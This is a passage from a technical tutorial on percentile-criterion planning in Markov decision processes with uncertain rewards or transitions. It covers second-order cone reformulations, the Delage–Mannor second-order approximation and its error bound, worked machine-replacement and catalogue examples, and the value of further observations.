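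Behzadian and colleagues note that if the guaranteed level $y$ is unacceptably low, decision makers can collect more data or find another way to decide. Delage and Mannor's 2007 paper included a strategy for when the planner can spend money, time or computation on reducing the uncertainty before committing to a policy. In the example, ten times the data in the same proportions would mean 90 observations of each good outcome and still none of the bad one. The risky action's guaranteed level at epsilon 0.05 would rise from 0.076 to about 0.230, about 0.13 above the safe action. A planner who judges policies by this level should spend at most that margin on such data, and only if the new observations could be relied on to repeat the old proportions.

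## Random rewards with known transitions

A planner sometimes knows how a system moves between states but not the reward for each step. For example, a factory may know how quickly its machines wear out but be unsure what repairs will cost. Delage and Mannor show how to solve the percentile problem efficiently in this setting if the unknown rewards are Gaussian.

Assume each observed reward equals the action's expected reward plus Gaussian noise with a known standard deviation of 4, and the planner starts from a very flat Gaussian prior. After $n$ observations, the posterior for the expected reward is Gaussian around the sample average, with standard deviation $4/\sqrt n$. In *Decision Making and Reinforcement Learning under Parameter Uncertainty*, a talk on his work with Delage and others, Mannor (2007) pointed out that a Gaussian prior on rewards stays Gaussian after every update, just as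 a Dirichlet prior on transitions stays Dirichlet.

### From a chance constraint to a deterministic problem

The unknown rewards form a vector $r$ that has one entry per state-action pair, with mean $\bar r$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. With known transitions, the flow constraints define a fixed set $\mathcal{M}$ of occupancy measures, and each $\mu$ in $\mathcal{M}$ corresponds to a stationary policy with return $r^\top\mu$.

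For a fixed policy, $\mu$ is a list of constants, so the return is a weighted sum of jointly Gaussian variables and is itself Gaussian. Its mean is $\bar r^\top\mu$ and its standard deviation is

$$\sigma(\mu)=\sqrt{\mu^\top\Sigma\,\mu}.$$

Let $\Phi$ be the standard normal distribution function. The probability of reaching a level $y$ is then

$$\Pr(r^\top\mu\ge y)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\bar r^\top\mu-y}{\sigma(\mu)}\right).$$

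The chance constraint requires this to be at least $1-\epsilon$. Since $\Phi$ is increasing, we can apply its inverse to both sides. With $z=\Phi^{-1}(1-\epsilon)$, the constraint becomes

$$y\ \le\ \bar r^\top\mu-z\,\sigma(\mu).$$

The planner wants the largest $y$, so the inequality holds with equality at the optimum and $y$ drops out:

$$\max_{\mu\in\mathcal{M}}\ \ \bar r^\top\mu-z\,\sqrt{\mu^\top\Sigma\,\mu}.$$

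The optimisation problem is now deterministic. The planner maximises the mean return minus $z$ standard deviations, where $z$ is 1.645 at epsilon 0.05, and recovers the policy from the optimal $\mu$ in the usual way. Without the standard deviation term, this is the linear programme for an ordinary MDP with the mean rewards.

### Second-order cone programs

The square root makes the problem nonlinear, but in a way that standard software handles well. A second-order cone program (SOCP) maximises or minimises a linear function of $x$ subject to finitely many constraints of the form

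$$\|A_i x+b_i\|_2\ \le\ c_i^\top x+d_i,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_2$ is the ordinary Euclidean length. The name comes from the set of pairs $(u,t)$ with $\|u\|_2\le t$, which has the shape of an ice-cream cone. Linear constraints are the special case in which $A_i$ and $b_i$ are zero.

The planner's problem takes this form once the square root is written as a norm, $\sqrt{\mu^\top\Sigma\mu}=\|\Sigma^{1/2}\mu\|_2$, where $\Sigma^{1/2}$ is the symmetric matrix whose square is $\Sigma$. The planner then maximises $\bar r^\top\mu-t$ subject to $z\,\|\Sigma^{1/2}\mu\|_2\le t$, where the new variable $t$ stands for the penalty. The programme has one variable per state-action pair plus $t$, the usual flow constraints, and a single cone constraint. Interior-point methods solve it to any desired accuracy in polynomial time. *Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity* (Ruan, Chen and Ho, 2023) lists CPLEX,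 Gurobi and MOSEK among the commercial solvers that do this efficiently.

The cone constraint only works if $z$ is non-negative, so epsilon can be at most 0.5. The standard deviation is convex in $\mu$, so subtracting a non-negative multiple of it leaves a concave objective, whose local maxima are all global. At epsilon 0.5, $z$ is zero and the planner maximises the mean. Above 0.5, $z$ is negative, so the objective is convex and increases with the standard deviation. Some deterministic policy is then optimal, but a search may stop at a local maximum that is not global, and the number of deterministic policies grows exponentially with the number of states.

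For Gaussian rewards, maximising CVaR is almost the same problem as maximising the quantile. Both equal the mean return minus a multiple of the standard deviation, and at epsilon 0.05 the multiple is 2.06 for CVaR and 1.645 for the quantile. Maximising CVaR at 0.05 therefore gives the same policy as maximising the quantile at about 0.02.

### An example in which randomising helps

As an example, suppose an MDP has one state and two actions. The planner has tried the first action once, observing a reward of 10, and the second sixteen times, observing an average reward of 8. With the noise and flat prior described above, the expected rewards have independent Gaussian posteriors, with mean 10 and standard deviation 4 for the first action, and mean 8 and standard deviation 1 for the second.

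Let $w$ be the probability of taking the first action. Per period, the return has mean $8+2w$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{16w^2+(1-w)^2}$. (At a discount factor of 0.9, the total return is ten times the per-period figure. Its standard deviation is also ten times as large, because the unknown rewards stay the same throughout the run.) At epsilon 0.05, the planner maximises

$$8+2w-1.645\sqrt{16w^2+(1-w)^2}.$$

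Setting the derivative to zero gives $w\approx0.13$. The mean is then 8.26, the standard deviation is 1.015, and the guaranteed level is 6.59. Always taking the first action guarantees 3.42, and always taking the second guarantees 6.36.

| Epsilon | Best share of first action | Guaranteed level | Always first | Always second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 10.00 | 10.00 | 8.00 |
| 0.2 | 22% | 7.45 | 6.63 | 7.16 |
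| 0.1 | 16% | 6.97 | 4.87 | 6.72 |
| 0.05 | 13% | 6.59 | 3.42 | 6.36 |
| 0.01 | 11% | 5.91 | 0.69 | 5.67 |

Although the first action is much more uncertain than the second, the planner should mix the two at every epsilon below about 0.31. As epsilon approaches zero, the first action's share falls towards 1/17, or about 6%, which minimises the standard deviation.

In an ordinary MDP, randomising cannot beat the best deterministic policy. The return is linear in the occupancy measure, and a linear function over a polytope reaches its maximum at a corner, which corresponds to a deterministic policy. Here the objective is curved, so its maximum can lie between the corners. As in a portfolio of several assets, independent errors partly cancel, so the standard deviation of a mixture is smaller than the weighted average of the two standard deviations. If the errors were perfectly correlated, they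 would not cancel, and the planner in this example would always take the second action. In the earlier example with a safe and a risky action, randomising could not help because only one action was uncertain.

Ruan and colleagues observe that randomised policies can be unworkable in some areas of medicine and are harder to evaluate after deployment. Requiring a deterministic policy adds yes-or-no variables to the programme, making it a mixed-integer problem without the polynomial-time guarantee.

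The guarantee of 6.59 applies to the average over the planner's coin tosses, so it suits a long run or a large fleet. A planner who tosses the coin only once gets one of the two actions, and the probability that that action's expected reward is below 6.59 is about 9.5%, not 5%. For a single choice, the second action is safer, with a guarantee of 6.36.

Mannor and Tsitsiklis, in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, found that randomising can also help when the variance comes from chance within a run. History-dependent policies can help there too, and finding the best policy is NP-hard in some cases even though the model is known. The variance in this section is easier to handle because it is a quadratic function of the occupancy measure.

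### What a planner gives up by not learning

Delage and Mannor's planner fixes the policy in advance. In the example, the planner takes the first action 13% of the time for ever, however good or bad that action's rewards turn out to be.

To see how much a fixed policy loses, suppose that the noise is absent from now on, so that trying the first action once more reveals its expected reward exactly. One simple rule is to take the first action once, keep taking it if the reward is at least 8, and otherwise switch to the second action for good. At a discount factor of 0.9, this rule guarantees about 6.83 per period at epsilon 0.05, compared with 6.59 for the best fixed mixture, and better rules exist. With noisy rewards, the planner would learn more slowly and gain less.

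The fixed policy makes sense if rewards become known too late to be useful, or if the planner has to commit to a schedule. Otherwise the SOCP gives a valid but unnecessarily low guarantee. If the policy could learn, the weights on the rewards would depend on the rewards themselves, so the return would no longer be Gaussian and the problem would lose the structure that makes it easy.

### Rewards that are not Gaussian

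The derivation requires every weighted sum of the rewards to have a distribution of the same shape. Elliptical distributions, whose density is constant on ellipsoids around the mean, also have this property, so only the multiplier of the standard deviation changes. Ruan and colleagues use this property for a family that includes the multivariate Student's t, which has heavier tails than the Gaussian. For a t with three degrees of freedom, the multiplier is 1.36 at epsilon 0.05 and 2.62 at 0.01, compared with 1.645 and 2.326 for the Gaussian. A planner who wrongly assumes Gaussian rewards would therefore be too cautious at 0.05 and not cautious enough at 0.01.

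Heavy tails also affect how well a planner can estimate the criterion. Ruan and colleagues simulated a planner who had 1,000 reward samples for each of two actions, one of which was better by a set margin. The rewards followed a Student's t-distribution with two, three or four degrees of freedom. The planner chose the better action markedly more often by comparing estimated 10% quantiles than by comparing estimates of CVaR, because CVaR averages over the tail and so, unlike a quantile, depends on a few extreme samples. This favours the percentile criterion when data are scarce, but a quantile leaves out the same extreme losses that make CVaR hard to estimate.

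Mannor states that the percentile problem is NP-hard for general reward distributions, even if the planner knows the transitions. A short construction from the independent set problem shows why. That problem, which is NP-hard, is to decide whether a network of $n$ points contains $k$ points of which no two are joined by a line. In the construction, each line becomes a state. The process starts in one of these states, chosen uniformly at random, and ends after the planner chooses one of the line's two endpoints.

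The rewards now depend on a single point, drawn uniformly from the $n$ points. If the current line touches the drawn point, naming the other endpoint gives a reward of $-1$. All other rewards are 0. A policy's return is 0 if it names the drawn point at every line that touches it, and negative otherwise. A policy can't do this for two joined points, because it can't name both ends of their shared line with certainty. So no two points for which a policy returns 0 are joined. Conversely, if no lines join the points in a set, a policy can name the member of the set at every line that touches one, and its return is then 0 whenever the drawn point is in the set. Some policy therefore reaches a return of 0 with probability at least $k/n$ exactly when the network contains $k$ points with no lines between them.

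The transitions in this construction are trivial, and the probability of success is easy to calculate for any one policy. The hard part is choosing which reward vectors to let the policy fail on. With Gaussian rewards the planner does not have to make this choice, because a policy's mean and standard deviation determine its probability of success.

Other distributions make even one policy hard to evaluate. If the rewards are independent and uniform on intervals, computing the exact probability that their weighted sum exceeds a threshold amounts to finding the volume of the part of a box on one side of a hyperplane. No polynomial-time method is known for this in high dimensions. Simulation gives a good estimate for moderate values of epsilon but needs very many samples when epsilon is tiny. Planners who know only some features of the distribution, such as its mean and covariance, can protect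 against every distribution with those features.

### The same policy as a worst case

The Gaussian problem is also a robust optimisation problem at every epsilon up to 0.5, and not only in the limit. Consider the ellipsoid of reward vectors around the mean

$$\mathcal{E}_z=\{\bar r+\Sigma^{1/2}u:\ \|u\|_2\le z\}.$$

For a fixed policy, the return under a member of this set is $\bar r^\top\mu+u^\top\Sigma^{1/2}\mu$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the second term is at least $-z\,\|\Sigma^{1/2}\mu\|_2$, and it equals that bound when $u$ has length $z$ and points directly against $\Sigma^{1/2}\mu$. Therefore

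$$\min_{r\in\mathcal{E}_z}\ r^\top\mu\ =\ \bar r^\top\mu-z\,\sqrt{\mu^\top\Sigma\,\mu},$$

which is the objective of the chance-constrained problem. A planner who maximises the worst-case return over an ellipsoid of radius $z$ arrives at the same policy and the same guaranteed level. As epsilon goes to zero, $z$ grows without limit and the ellipsoid expands to cover every possible reward vector.

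In the one-state example at epsilon 0.05, the worst reward in the ellipsoid for the best mixture is 6.59 for both actions. If one action's reward were higher, the planner could improve the guarantee by taking that action more often. The ellipsoid is not rectangular, since a very bad reward for one action limits how bad the other's can be. If each reward could instead fall by 1.645 standard deviations separately, the worst rewards would be 3.42 for the first action and 6.36 for the second. The planner would then always take the second action and guarantee 6.36.

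The ellipsoid contains the true rewards with probability far below $1-\epsilon$, and the chance constraint does not require a higher probability. The squared length of $u$ is a sum of squares of independent standard normal variables, one for each uncertain reward, so it has a chi-squared distribution. With two rewards, the ellipsoid of radius 1.645 contains the true rewards with probability 74%. With ten, the probability is about 1.2%, and an ellipsoid would need a radius of 4.28 to contain them with probability 95%.

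The small ellipsoid is still enough. The chosen policy's return is at least $y$ for every reward vector on one side of a flat boundary, and the ellipsoid lies on that side, touching the boundary. Nearly all reward vectors outside the ellipsoid are also on that side, many because they differ from the mean in ways that raise the policy's return or hardly affect it.

With the larger set, a planner who asks for 95% confidence gets far more protection than requested and a lower guaranteed return. Suppose there are ten actions whose rewards have independent posteriors with mean 10 and standard deviation 3. The best policy takes each action a tenth of the time, which gives a standard deviation of 0.95. With radius 1.645, the guaranteed return is 8.44, and the return falls below that level with probability 5%. With radius 4.28, the stated guarantee drops to 5.94, and the return falls below it with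 a probability of about one in 100,000.

A set therefore does not need to contain the true rewards with probability $1-\epsilon$ to give the right guarantee, although doing so is sufficient. The larger ellipsoid gives a lower bound for every policy, and all of these bounds hold together with probability at least 95%. That would be useful if someone else chose among the policies later with better information about the rewards. A planner who commits to one policy based on the posterior needs only the bound for that policy.

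### Replacing machines

Delage and Mannor illustrated the method with a machine-replacement problem, and Mannor's talk includes a version with Gaussian costs. A machine passes through 50 states as it ages. In each state, the factory can repair it, which makes it as good as new, or let it keep running. A repair costs 130 on average, with a variance of 1 in the earlier states and 20 in state 50. Letting the machine run costs almost nothing before state 50. In state 50 it costs only 100 on average, but with a variance of 800, or a standard deviation of about 28.

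Mannor compared the simulated costs of three policies: a nominal one that uses the mean costs, a robust one, and a chance-constrained one. The differences follow from the cost distributions. The table shows the costs of the main options at epsilon 0.01, discounted to the period when the machine reaches state 50. It leaves out the near-zero costs of waiting and uses a discount factor of 0.8, as *Distributionally Robust Counterpart in Markov Decision Processes* (Yu and Xu, 2015) does in a similar experiment.

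| Policy | Mean cost | Standard deviation | Cost not exceeded with probability 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never repair | 100 | 28.3 | 165.8 |
| Repair in state 49 | 162.5 | 1.3 | 165.4 |
| Always repair in state 50 | 130 | 4.5 | 140.4 |
| Repair in state 50 with probability 0.9 | 127.0 | 4.9 | 138.4 |

The nominal planner never repairs, because 100 is less than 130. Repairing in state 49 avoids the uncertain last state, but paying 130 a period earlier is equivalent to paying 162.5 in state 50, so this policy is over 60% more expensive on average than never repairing and barely better at the 99% level. The chance-constrained planner waits until state 50 and then repairs about nine times in ten. In a factory with many machines of the same type, this means repairing about nine of every ten machines that reach state 50. Most of the improvement comes from repairing at the right time, and randomising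 reduces the cost by only another 2.

Yu and Xu ran their version 10,000 times, with a variance of 10 for repairs in the last two states. They did not test the chance-constrained policy. The average cost, discounted back to a new machine, was 0.0018 for the nominal policy, which never repairs, and 0.0029 for the robust policy, which repairs in state 49. A distributionally robust policy that repairs in state 50 averaged 0.0023. These costs are small because the first large cost is almost fifty periods away.

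The robust policy in that experiment is more cautious than the reported uncertainty set requires. Yu and Xu allowed costs in state 50 to lie up to four standard deviations from the mean. A repair in that state therefore costs at most about 143, or 114 when discounted to state 49. This is less than the average cost of repairing in state 49, so a worst-case planner should have waited.

However, an uncertainty set chosen to contain the true costs would lead to early repair. With 50 states and two actions there are 100 uncertain costs, and an ellipsoid that contains all of them with probability 99% has a radius of 11.65. Under Mannor's cost distributions, the worst-case cost, valued as of state 50, is 182 for a repair in state 50 and 177 for a repair in state 49. Even when randomisation is allowed, the best policy against this ellipsoid repairs in state 49 about 72% of the time. The chance constraint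 requires a radius of only 2.33, which gives the planner no reason to repair before state 50.

The experiment illustrates the method but does not test it. Its designers deliberately made the last state risky and drew the simulated costs from the same Gaussian distributions that the planner assumed, so the chance-constrained policy was bound to do best on its own criterion. Real repair costs cannot be negative and may have a long upper tail, so the policy's performance with them would depend on how well a Gaussian describes them at the 99% level.

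## Random transitions with known rewards

A factory manager may know exactly what each repair costs but not how quickly the machines break down. The rewards are then fixed numbers, and the posterior covers only the transition probabilities. The second-order cone program for Gaussian rewards does not apply, and Delage and Mannor solved this version of the problem approximately.

### The return as a function of the transitions

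As before, the return of a stationary policy $\pi$ is

$$R(\pi,P)=p_0^\top (I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1} r_\pi .$$

The inverse $(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}$ equals the infinite sum $I+\gamma P_\pi+\gamma^2P_\pi^2+\dots$, so the term for period $t$ multiplies $t$ copies of the same uncertain matrix. An error in one of a state's transition probabilities affects every later period in which the process passes through that state.

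The earlier process, which pays 1 per period until it ends, has a return of $1/(1-\gamma p)$ if it survives each period with probability $p$. At $\gamma=0.9$, this is 3.57 for $p=0.8$, 5.26 for $p=0.9$ and 10 for $p=1$. Raising $p$ from 0.8 to 0.9 therefore adds 1.69 to the return, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 adds 4.74.

A policy's occupancy measure now differs from model to model, so its return is a ratio of polynomials in the unknown transition probabilities instead of a weighted sum of Gaussian variables. This ratio generally has no standard distribution, even if the probabilities do.

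### Posteriors from counts

With a Dirichlet prior, the planner gets the posterior by simply adding the observed transition counts to the prior's parameters. If the resulting parameters for a state-action pair are $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_k$, with sum $A$, the posterior mean of the $j$th probability is $m_j=\alpha_j/A$, its variance is $m_j(1-m_j)/(A+1)$, and its covariance with the $i$th probability is $-m_i m_j/(A+1)$. The covariances are negative because the probabilities must sum to one.

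Russel and Petrik, in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, use a small example with three possible next states, worth 10, 5 and −1. The planner has seen four moves to the first, six to the second and one to the third. With a uniform prior, the posterior is Dirichlet(5,7,2). The observed frequencies give an expected value of 6.27. The posterior mean is only 5.93, because the uniform prior has the same effect as one extra visit to each state, including the worst one. The standard deviation is 0.94, and the guaranteed level at epsilon 0.2 is about 5.2. The true probabilities are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, which give a value of 5.3. Russel and Petrik print 5.8 for the guaranteed level and 6.3 for the true value, but both are too high for the inputs. Under this posterior, the value falls below 5.8 with probability about 43%, rather than the 20% that epsilon allows.

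This example has only one uncertain move, so the value is linear in the unknown probabilities, as in the Dirichlet(10,10,1) example. The matrix inverse makes a difference only when the process can return to a state with uncertain transitions or pass through several such states.

### NP-hardness

Mannor states that percentile optimisation is NP-hard in general. With a small change, the reduction from the independent set problem used above for random rewards also shows this for random transitions.

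In that construction, the planner chooses one endpoint of each line in a network, and a randomly drawn point determines which choices are wrong and give a reward of −1. The rewards become known if wrong choices instead lead to a bad state with a fixed reward of −1 and all other choices lead to a state with reward 0. The drawn point then determines where each choice leads.

A policy's return is 0 if it never enters the bad state and negative otherwise, so the rest of the argument is unchanged. A fast method for the percentile problem would therefore also solve the independent set problem.

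In this construction, one random draw fixes the transitions in every state at once. Posteriors from counts are usually much simpler, because the Dirichlet distributions for different state-action pairs are independent. The construction shows that no efficient method can handle every distribution over the transitions unless P = NP, but it does not show that the problem is hard for these simpler posteriors.

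Evaluating a single policy is much easier than searching over policies. The planner can draw 1,000 models from the posterior, compute the policy's return under each by solving a set of linear equations, and take the 50th lowest return as an estimate of the guaranteed level at epsilon 0.05.

### The second-order approximation

Delage and Mannor replace the percentile problem with the maximisation of a function $F$, which needs only the mean and covariance of the posterior. The derivation starts with a fixed policy $\pi$. Let $\hat P_\pi$ be the posterior mean of its transition matrix and $\tilde P=P_\pi-\hat P_\pi$ the error. Define

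$$\hat X=(I-\gamma\hat P_\pi)^{-1},\qquad \hat V=\hat X r_\pi .$$

The entry $\hat X(s,s')$ is the expected discounted number of visits to $s'$ when the process starts in $s$ and follows the mean transitions. The vector $\hat V$ contains the return from each starting state under those same transitions. For small errors, the inverse expands as

$$(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}=\hat X+\gamma\hat X\tilde P\hat X+\gamma^2\hat X\tilde P\hat X\tilde P\hat X+\dots$$

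Next, we average over the posterior. The term with a single $\tilde P$ disappears because the error has mean zero. In the term with two, products of errors from different states also average to zero because the posteriors of different states are independent. This leaves only products of errors in the transitions out of the same state.

Let $M_{s,a}$ be the posterior covariance matrix of the next-state probabilities for action $a$ in state $s$. The covariance for state $s$ under the policy is

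$$C_s=\sum_a\pi(s,a)^2M_{s,a}.$$

The average of $\tilde P\hat X\tilde P$ is then a matrix $\hat Q$ with entries

$$\hat Q(s,s')=\sum_k \hat X(k,s)\,C_s(k,s').$$

Dropping all terms of third order and above gives

$$F(\pi)=p_0^\top\hat V+\gamma^2\,p_0^\top\hat X\hat Q\hat V .$$

The first term is the return under the mean transitions, and the second corrects for uncertainty. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues include one more term in their expression for the posterior mean of the return. That term is zero here because the errors in each row of probabilities sum to zero.

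The correction comes entirely from loops, because the factor $\hat X(k,s)$ measures how often the process revisits $s$ after moving from $s$ to $k$. If it can never revisit $s$, an error in the transitions out of $s$ affects each run at most once, and $F$ reduces to the return under the mean transitions.

Mannor argues that the approximation is good because most third-order terms cancel out. For example, suppose machines of a new type earn 1 per period until they break down for good, and they survived nine of ten test periods. With a uniform prior, the survival probability $p$ has a Beta(10,2) posterior, which is a Dirichlet distribution with two outcomes. Its mean is 0.833 and its variance is 0.0107. At $\gamma=0.9$, the return under the mean transitions is 4. The correction is $\gamma^2\times4^3\times0.0107$, or 0.55, so $F$ is 4.55. The exact average return is 4.56. The close agreement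 is partly luck, because the third- and fourth-order terms are −0.19 and 0.29 and largely offset each other.

### Epsilon does not appear in F

The formula for $F$ approximates the average return over the posterior and does not contain epsilon, so maximising it gives the same policy whether the planner accepts a 50% or a 1% risk of falling short. In the Dirichlet(10,10,1) example, maximising $F$ always selects the risky action, although the safe action has the higher guaranteed level at every epsilon below 0.078.

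The correction can even make the choice worse. Suppose the factory could instead use an established type of machine with a known return of 4.2.

| | New type | Established type |
|---|---|---|
| Return under the mean transitions | 4.00 | 4.20 |
| F | 4.55 | 4.20 |
| Guaranteed level at epsilon 0.05 | 2.34 | 4.20 |

A planner who ignores uncertainty picks the established type, while one who maximises $F$ picks the new type, which has a 48% probability of returning less than 4.2. The correction is positive because the return curves upwards in $p$, so a very durable machine gains more than a fragile one loses. If the process lost 1 in every period until it ended, the correction would be −0.55 and would count against the uncertain option. The correction's sign therefore depends on whether staying in the loop is profitable, so it doesn't reliably penalise risk.

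### The error bound

Even so, Delage and Mannor prove that maximising $F$ comes close to solving the percentile problem when data are plentiful. Let $N^*$ be the smallest number of observed transitions for any state-action pair. As Ghavamzadeh and colleagues restate the theorem, for epsilon up to 0.5 the guaranteed level of the policy that maximises $F$ is within

$$O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{\epsilon N^*}}\right)$$

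of the best possible.

The theorem can hold even though $F$ ignores epsilon because, with enough data, the mean and the quantile of every policy are close together. Suppose a policy's return has mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over the posterior. By a one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality, whatever the shape of the distribution, the epsilon-quantile is at least $m-\sigma/\sqrt\epsilon$ and, for epsilon up to 0.5, at most $m+\sigma$. The quantile of the policy with the best mean is therefore at most about $\sigma+\sigma/\sqrt\epsilon$ below the best quantile, where $\sigma$ is now the larger of the two policies' standard deviations. Posterior standard deviations shrink like one over the square root of the number of observations, so this gap is of order $1/\sqrt{\epsilon N^*}$.

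The bound weakens as epsilon approaches zero because a quantile deep in the tail can be far below the mean. With $N^*=100$, the factor $1/\sqrt{\epsilon N^*}$ is 0.14 at epsilon 0.5, 0.45 at 0.05 and 3.2 at 0.001. The planner needs five times as many observations of the least-tried pair to keep the same bound when epsilon falls from 0.05 to 0.01. For any fixed amount of data, a small enough epsilon makes the bound larger than the whole range of possible returns, so the theorem gives no information about the worst-case limit.

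The bound also depends on the least-tried pair, even if that pair is irrelevant. If the planner has tried one action only twice, $N^*$ is 2 even if every other count is in the thousands. This caution is justified if the rarely tried action looks attractive, since the planner might adopt it after two lucky observations. But if every sensible policy avoids the action, the bound is much too pessimistic.

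The constant hidden in the $O$ notation depends on the size of the rewards and on the discount factor, and it grows as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Russel and Petrik say that second-order approximations give good solutions and are tractable, but offer no guarantees and are not general. The theorem describes how the error shrinks with more data, but it does not give a planner a number $y$ that the return will reach with probability 95%. To get that number, the planner has to estimate the chosen policy's quantile separately, for example by drawing models from the posterior.

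The same argument applies to a planner who maximises the return under the mean transitions. The correction in $F$ is of order $1/N^*$, smaller than the error of order $1/\sqrt{N^*}$ that the theorem allows, so the theorem does not show that including the correction raises the guaranteed level. If the new machine had been tested for 118 periods instead of ten, with 99 survivals and 19 breakdowns, its $F$ would be 4.06 and its guaranteed level 3.30. All three criteria in the table would then favour the established type.

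A criterion closer to the one for Gaussian rewards would subtract a multiple of the standard deviation. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues give a second-order approximation for the variance as well, and note that it can be used to build confidence intervals around the estimated return. Its leading term is

$$\sigma^2(\pi)\approx\gamma^2\sum_s\big(p_0^\top\hat X\big)_s^2\;\hat V^\top C_s\hat V .$$

For the new machine with ten test periods, this gives a standard deviation of 1.49. Subtracting 1.645 times that from $F$ gives 2.11, which is fairly close to the exact guaranteed level of 2.34 and correctly ranks the new type below the established one. The normal multiplier is only rough for a skewed return, and it becomes less reliable as epsilon falls.

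### Maximising F

Computing $F$ for a given policy takes only a matrix inverse and some multiplication. Finding the best policy is harder because $F$ is not concave. The return under the mean transitions isn't concave in the policy either, but switching to occupancy measures turns its maximisation into a linear programme. The correction multiplies several policy-dependent quantities together, so it stays nonlinear after the same switch. A step-by-step search may therefore stop at a local maximum well below the best value.

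Ghavamzadeh and colleagues report that global optimisation nevertheless produces useful policies in practice. Mannor estimated that solvers in 2007 could handle about 1,000 states when accounting for uncertainty, compared with about 10,000 for ordinary MDPs.

The derivation also assumes that the posteriors of different states are independent. The hierarchical priors that Behzadian and colleagues recommend for scarce data violate this assumption by linking similar states. Products of errors from different states then no longer average to zero, and the formula for $\hat Q$ needs further terms.

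### Evidence from a mail-order catalogue

The most detailed evidence on the size of these errors comes from a women's clothing retailer that mailed catalogues. Mannor describes a data set of 1.7 million customers with four to six years of mailing and purchase history. The MDP had 64 states, formed by dividing customers into quartiles by how recently they had bought, how often, and how much they had spent. A model estimated from all the customers served as the truth, and the model was then re-estimated from each of 250 sub-samples of 657,000 observations each.

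The estimated average values ranged from roughly \$24 to \$31, with a standard deviation of \$2. This is a large spread for so much data and only 64 states. Mannor reports that the second-order formulas for bias and variance were accurate when tested on data.

Those formulas apply to a fixed policy. To measure the extra bias from optimising the policy, Mannor split the data in two, found the best policy on one part and evaluated it on the other, with calibration samples of up to 20% of the data. Any planner with enough data can run the same check.

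The catalogue study supports the approximation of the mean and variance on which $F$ depends. It does not test the percentile criterion, because it does not compare the guaranteed level of the policy that maximises $F$ with that of other policies. A fair comparison must include the policy that maximises the return under the mean transitions, since the theorem does not separate that policy from the one that maximises $F$. It must also include small values of epsilon and some rarely tried actions, where the bound is weakest.

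### Paying for more observations

The exploration strategy that Delage and Mannor proposed in 2007 applies when a planner can pay to reduce the uncertainty. Under the percentile criterion, a natural measure of an observation's value is how much it raises the guaranteed level. For each possible outcome, the planner updates the counts and finds the best policy again, then averages the new guaranteed levels using the current probabilities of the outcomes. The observation is worth buying if this average exceeds the present level by more than the cost.

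If the factory has to use the new type of machine, its guaranteed level at epsilon 0.05 is 2.34. The machine survives one more test period with probability 10/12, which would raise the level to 2.47. Otherwise it breaks down, which would lower the level to 2.02. The average level after the test is 2.40, so the test is worth about 0.06.

If the established type is also available, the same test is worth nothing, because the factory will choose the established type whatever the outcome. Lifting the new type's guaranteed level above 4.2 would take 18 more survivals in a row, which has a probability of about 14%. Yet learning $p$ exactly would be worth 0.84, because the factory could then choose the better type each time and average 5.04. A planner who considers one observation at a time would never start testing, even if tests were almost free, so observations have to be valued in batches.

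This method can also give information a negative value. Suppose a project loses 1 with probability 4% and otherwise breaks even, so its guaranteed level at epsilon 0.05 is 0. A free test is equally likely to lower the probability of a loss to zero or raise it to 8%. The guaranteed level after the test is then 0 or −1, with an average of −0.5. The test appears to make the planner worse off, even though the planner doesn't have to act on the result.

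Alternatively, the planner can treat testing and the later choice as one plan and apply the percentile criterion to that plan's return, using the posterior from before the test. Free information then never reduces the best guaranteed level, because the planner can ignore it. By this measure, however, even learning $p$ exactly is worth nothing to the factory at epsilon 0.05, because there is a 48% probability that the new type turns out to be worse, and the factory then still gets 4.2. A planner with a testing budget has to decide which of the two measures matters.

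An observation is valuable only if it could change what the planner does or the level the planner can promise. Always testing the least-tried pair improves the theorem's bound fastest, because the bound depends on $N^*$, but it may not improve the policy.

### Stationary policies and later learning

An agent observes transitions simply by following its policy, but a stationary policy cannot use these observations. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues note that methods such as Delage and Mannor's avoid the complication of history-dependent policies by searching only among policies that do not depend on the past.

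Recall the three-state example, in which the first action leads to the good state with probability $p$ and the second with probability $1-p$. After six successes in ten trials, the best stationary policy at epsilon 0.05 is to toss a fair coin each time, which returns 2.37 whatever $p$ is. A planner with a very short memory can do better. The rule is to start with a coin toss, repeat an action if it led to the good state, and switch if it led to the bad one. After the first choice, this rule picks the first action with probability $p$ every time, so it reaches the good state with probability

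$$p^2+(1-p)^2=\tfrac12+2\left(p-\tfrac12\right)^2 .$$

This is above one half for every $p$ except $p = 1/2$, so the rule matches the coin toss under that model and does better under all the others. Its average return over the posterior is 2.57.

The guaranteed level hardly changes, however. Models with $p$ close to one half determine it, and in those models both actions are almost equally good, so learning helps little. Even a planner who knew $p$ from the start would have a guaranteed level of only 2.42 at epsilon 0.05. The stationary restriction lowers this planner's guaranteed return by at most 0.05, but its average return by about 0.2 or more. The reduction in the guarantee is larger when learning also helps under the unfavourable models, as in the earlier one-state example with random rewards.

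Policies that learn are much harder to optimise, so a compromise for many applications is to use a stationary policy for a while, update the posterior and solve the problem again. A retailer that can post catalogues every two weeks could do this 26 times a year. Each new solution has its own guaranteed level, based on the latest counts. The original guarantee applies only if the planner keeps the original policy, and none of the guarantees covers the return of the whole sequence of revised policies.

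## A finite list of possible models

Gaussian rewards and Dirichlet transitions suit only some problems. A more general approach uses a finite list of complete models, each with its own rewards, transition probabilities and probability of being the true model. The list can come from experts or competing estimates. Meraklı and Küçükyavuz mention medical planning, where several tools in the clinical literature give different transition probabilities for the same disease. The models can also be random draws from a posterior.

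Each entry in the list is a complete model, so the list can represent any dependence between states. *Solving Uncertain MDPs with Objectives that are Separable over Instantiations* (Adulyasak, Varakantham and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a rescue robot in a damaged building. If one part of the building has collapsed, the parts next to it are more likely to collapse too. A list of possible maps can represent this dependence, which would be lost if each state had a separate posterior.

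### Choosing which models to leave unprotected

Suppose there are 20 equally likely models and epsilon is 0.1. The policy may then fall short of the guaranteed level in two of them. The planner chooses two models to leave unprotected and maximises the worst return over the other 18. In general, with models $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_n$ that have probabilities $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$, the problem is

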